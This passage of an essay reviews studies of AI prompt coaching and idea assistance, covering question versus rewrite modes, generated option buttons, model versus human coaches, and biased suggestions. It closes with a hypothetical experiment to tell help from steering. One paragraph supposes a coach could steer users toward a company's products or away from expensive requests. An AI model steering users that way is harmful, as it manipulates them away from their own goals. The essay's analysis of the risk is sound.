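- **Questions.** GPT-4.1 offered facts and analogies to help people find alternative ideas, then asked questions about the idea they chose.
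- **Suggestions.** The model proposed three alternatives and then three ways to develop the idea. People revised it themselves.
- **Model rewrite.** People wrote up to ten words, and the model turned them into a full idea that they could edit.
- **Plain chatbot.** People used the model however they liked.
- **No AI.** People worked alone.

Four experts from a car manufacturer rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. To measure diversity, the researchers represented each idea's meaning as a list of numbers and calculated its distance from the average of the other ideas in its group.

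| Average | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Model rewrite | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Plain chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only the questions and the model rewrite produced significantly better ideas than working alone. The rewrite took the least effort but made people's ideas more alike. The questions led to more varied ideas and a stronger feeling of ownership than the rewrite. Maier and colleagues describe the questions as preserving ownership, although people who worked without AI felt more of it.

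Twenty conversations from each AI group help explain the difference. In the rewrite group, 90% of people accepted the model's version without developing it further. In the question group, 60% developed their idea substantially, and the other 40% went further and added something new. For example, one person suggested using car cameras for video calls. The model mentioned that the cameras could see in low light and infrared, and the person then came up with a system for detecting threats.

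In this case the useful part was a fact rather than a question. The question mode combined facts, analogies and questions, so the experiment can't show that questions alone would have worked. People in the rewrite group also had little to feel ownership of because of the ten-word limit.

The second experiment fixed the problem with the limit by giving all 640 participants up to 15 words for their first idea. They had to invent a product for university students that would sell for less than £40, and students rated the results. Questions and model rewrites again improved quality by similar amounts, while suggestions and the plain chatbot did not.

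The diversity results changed, however. Questions still beat a single model rewrite, but suggestions now did very well, and the plain chatbot produced more varied ideas than the questions did. Whether questions lead to more diverse ideas therefore depends on the task and on what they are compared with.

Another group in this experiment chose between the model's suggestions at each stage. This group felt less ownership than the group that got a single rewrite, and both felt less than the question group. Choosing more often did not make people feel that the idea was theirs, perhaps because the model had written all the options. The participant in Wang and Pushkarna's study who picked from options at every step had a similar problem.

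Better product ideas don't necessarily make people more willing to buy. Students were about equally willing to buy the products from the question group and from the group that chose at each stage (2.51 and 2.50 on average). Products from the single rewrite averaged 2.24, below the 2.34 for products that people had invented alone, although Maier and colleagues also credit the single rewrite with greater willingness to buy.

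Neither experiment measured effective control, because the raters judged whether an idea was good, not whether it was what its author intended. But the conversations show whether the person or the model did the thinking, and a person who accepts the model's version unchanged has contributed little beyond the first few words.

### Buttons made for each request

Questions take effort to answer. Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this effort in *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* by having a language model create option buttons for each request.

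Suppose a user asks for an explanation of a spreadsheet formula. Based on the request, the system displays options for the level of detail, the focus and the learning objective. It preselects a choice for each and immediately answers using those choices. If the user changes "Basic" to "Advanced", or switches the objective from applying the formula to troubleshooting, the system changes the prompt and writes a new answer. Users can also type what else they want to control, such as the structure, and the system adds buttons for it. Pinned options also apply to later requests.

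Sixteen people used this system, with its generated buttons, and a version that showed the same list of options for every request. On a scale from 1 (strongly preferred the generated buttons) to 7 (strongly preferred the fixed list), the median rating was 2. People felt slightly more successful with the generated buttons, although these also took slightly more thought and work. They said the buttons made it easier to give context and encouraged them to explore, but they found it hard to tell how each one would change the answer.

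A fixed list of buttons is easier to learn because the buttons stay the same. Generated buttons fit the request better, but the user has to interpret new ones every time. Each click also produces a completely new answer, so it is harder to see what the button itself changed.

Drosos and colleagues left a plain chatbot out of their comparison because people in an earlier survey had said they wanted more control than chat gave them. The study therefore shows which kind of button people prefer, but not whether either kind gives more control than typing "explain it for an expert" into a chatbot.

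Unlike a question, the preselected choices don't delay the answer. They also show the user some of the assumptions behind it.

### How models coach compared with people

In *DIGITAL COACH*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded human experts teaching novices to use programs such as Excel and Blender. They had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write what a coach should say at the same points. Direct instructions made up more than 45% of each model's coaching, compared with 30% of the experts'. The models explained less than the experts and rarely asked learners anything.

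Giving the models a list of coaching methods hardly changed this. But when the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro which method the human coach had used at a given moment, other experts ranked its comments higher than those it wrote without this information. Gemini could evidently explain or diagnose when told to, but was worse at choosing when to do so.

Ten learners also worked with a live coach based on Gemini 3 Flash, which gave an instruction every 20 seconds and answered questions. The researchers coded 294 breakdowns in these sessions. In 122 the coach misread the screen, and in 93 it repeated an instruction without finding out what was wrong. It told one learner to click a button that didn't exist, and kept repeating the instruction.

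Learners did matched tasks on their own before and after each session. Their average score rose from 13% to 45% with the model and from 33% to 88% with human coaches. These gains were 37% of the possible improvement with the model and 82% with human coaches. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two groups started at different levels and only the human coaches could draw on the learner's screen.

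Across both groups, learners improved more when their coach spent more time diagnosing errors (a correlation of 0.69) and less when the coach relied more on direct instructions (−0.48). Diagnosis may help people learn, but the correlations could also reflect other differences between human and model coaches, because the human coaches diagnosed more and got better results.

A prompt coach has an easier task in one respect because it can read the whole request and doesn't have to follow a screen. But it could still tend to give instructions in the same way. If a user's drafts keep sounding too eager, it may advise them to specify a tone. A good human coach would instead ask what the user is replying to, and learn that the message is about a job they don't want.

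### Whether the skill lasts

Learners in Chen, Ji and colleagues' study did the final tasks soon after the coaching, so the results show what they could do alone but not what they remembered weeks later. Participants in the prompt-coaching experiments reported greater confidence, which is even weaker evidence of learning. People can feel more confident because the coach approved their last prompt, and then forget what made it better.

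Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which ideas and strategies from a language model improved people's performance on creative tasks but could make them worse at later tasks they did alone. The participants in that research read lists prepared in advance, so a coach that makes people do their own thinking might not have this effect.

For a direct test, researchers could ask coached and uncoached people to write prompts for new tasks a few weeks later, with the coach switched off, and compare the outputs with goals the participants wrote down beforehand. Some lessons should last longer than others. Saying who will read an e-mail helps with any model, but a trick for getting one image generator to draw hands may not work with the next.

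### Help or steering?

The best argument that coaching increases control is that people can't choose between possibilities they don't know about. Most participants in Chen, Lee and colleagues' study thought their prompts were sufficient until the coach showed them otherwise. The model also influences uncoached users, because it fills every gap in a request with its own defaults. If an image generator draws every nurse as a woman, a warning about this lets users make a decision that the model would otherwise have made without alerting them. Users can always reject the coach's suggestions.

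One objection to coaching is that the designer decides which possibilities to mention. The inclusiveness coach raised gender stereotypes but presumably not whether the forest should look damp. Ready-made wording is also easier to accept than to replace, and people readily accepted it in the experiments with model rewrites. They may then feel more confident, even though the result fits the designer's preferences better than their own. A company could use the same method to promote its products or discourage requests that are expensive to process.

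*I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) bears on both arguments because it randomly varied the direction of the coaching. In the experiment, 160 people either read about prejudice against disabled people or chatted with a simulated disabled character. During the chat, some participants saw private suggestions for biased replies, some saw suggestions for inclusive ones, and some saw none. Everyone rated short scenes, half of which showed prejudice, before and after the reading or chat.

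People often rejected the biased suggestions and used the inclusive ones, which supports the view that users can judge a coach's advice for themselves. However, openly biased advice is easier to spot than a suggestion that leaves out a detail without saying so. The biased suggestions also made people better at telling prejudiced scenes from neutral ones, perhaps because the bad advice made them more wary, and led them to judge the scenes more negatively overall. A coach can therefore influence people who refuse its advice, so counting how often they accept it doesn't measure its influence.

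A similar experiment could test whether a coach in a generative tool helps people get what they want or steers them towards something else. In an invented example, 300 people want a party invitation. Half write down beforehand that they want a formal one, and the other half a casual one. The researchers randomly give them a coach that favours formal invitations, a coach that favours casual ones or no coach, with 50 people from each half in each group. The table shows how many end up with a formal invitation.

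| | Formal coach | Casual coach | No coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted formal | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Wanted casual | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The influence of people's own goals is the difference between the rows. Without a coach, it is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points. With a coach, averaged over both kinds of coach, it is 80 − 30 = 50 points, so coaching helped people get what they had asked for. The influence of the coach is the difference between the first two columns, which is 65 − 45 = 20 points, so the coaches also steered people.

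The average also doesn't show the loss to people who wanted a casual invitation. With the formal coach, 40% of them ended up with a formal one, compared with 30% without a coach. They would have been better off without the coach, even if they enjoyed the coaching and felt in control.

The test works less well for people who had no clear goal, or who changed their minds for good reasons after talking to the coach. A few days later, researchers could show these people several unlabeled invitations, some made with each kind of coaching and some with none. If people who had the formal coach mostly pick casual invitations, the coach probably talked them into something they didn't want. If they still pick formal ones, the coach may have helped them discover a preference or given them a new one, and researchers can't tell which from the choice alone.
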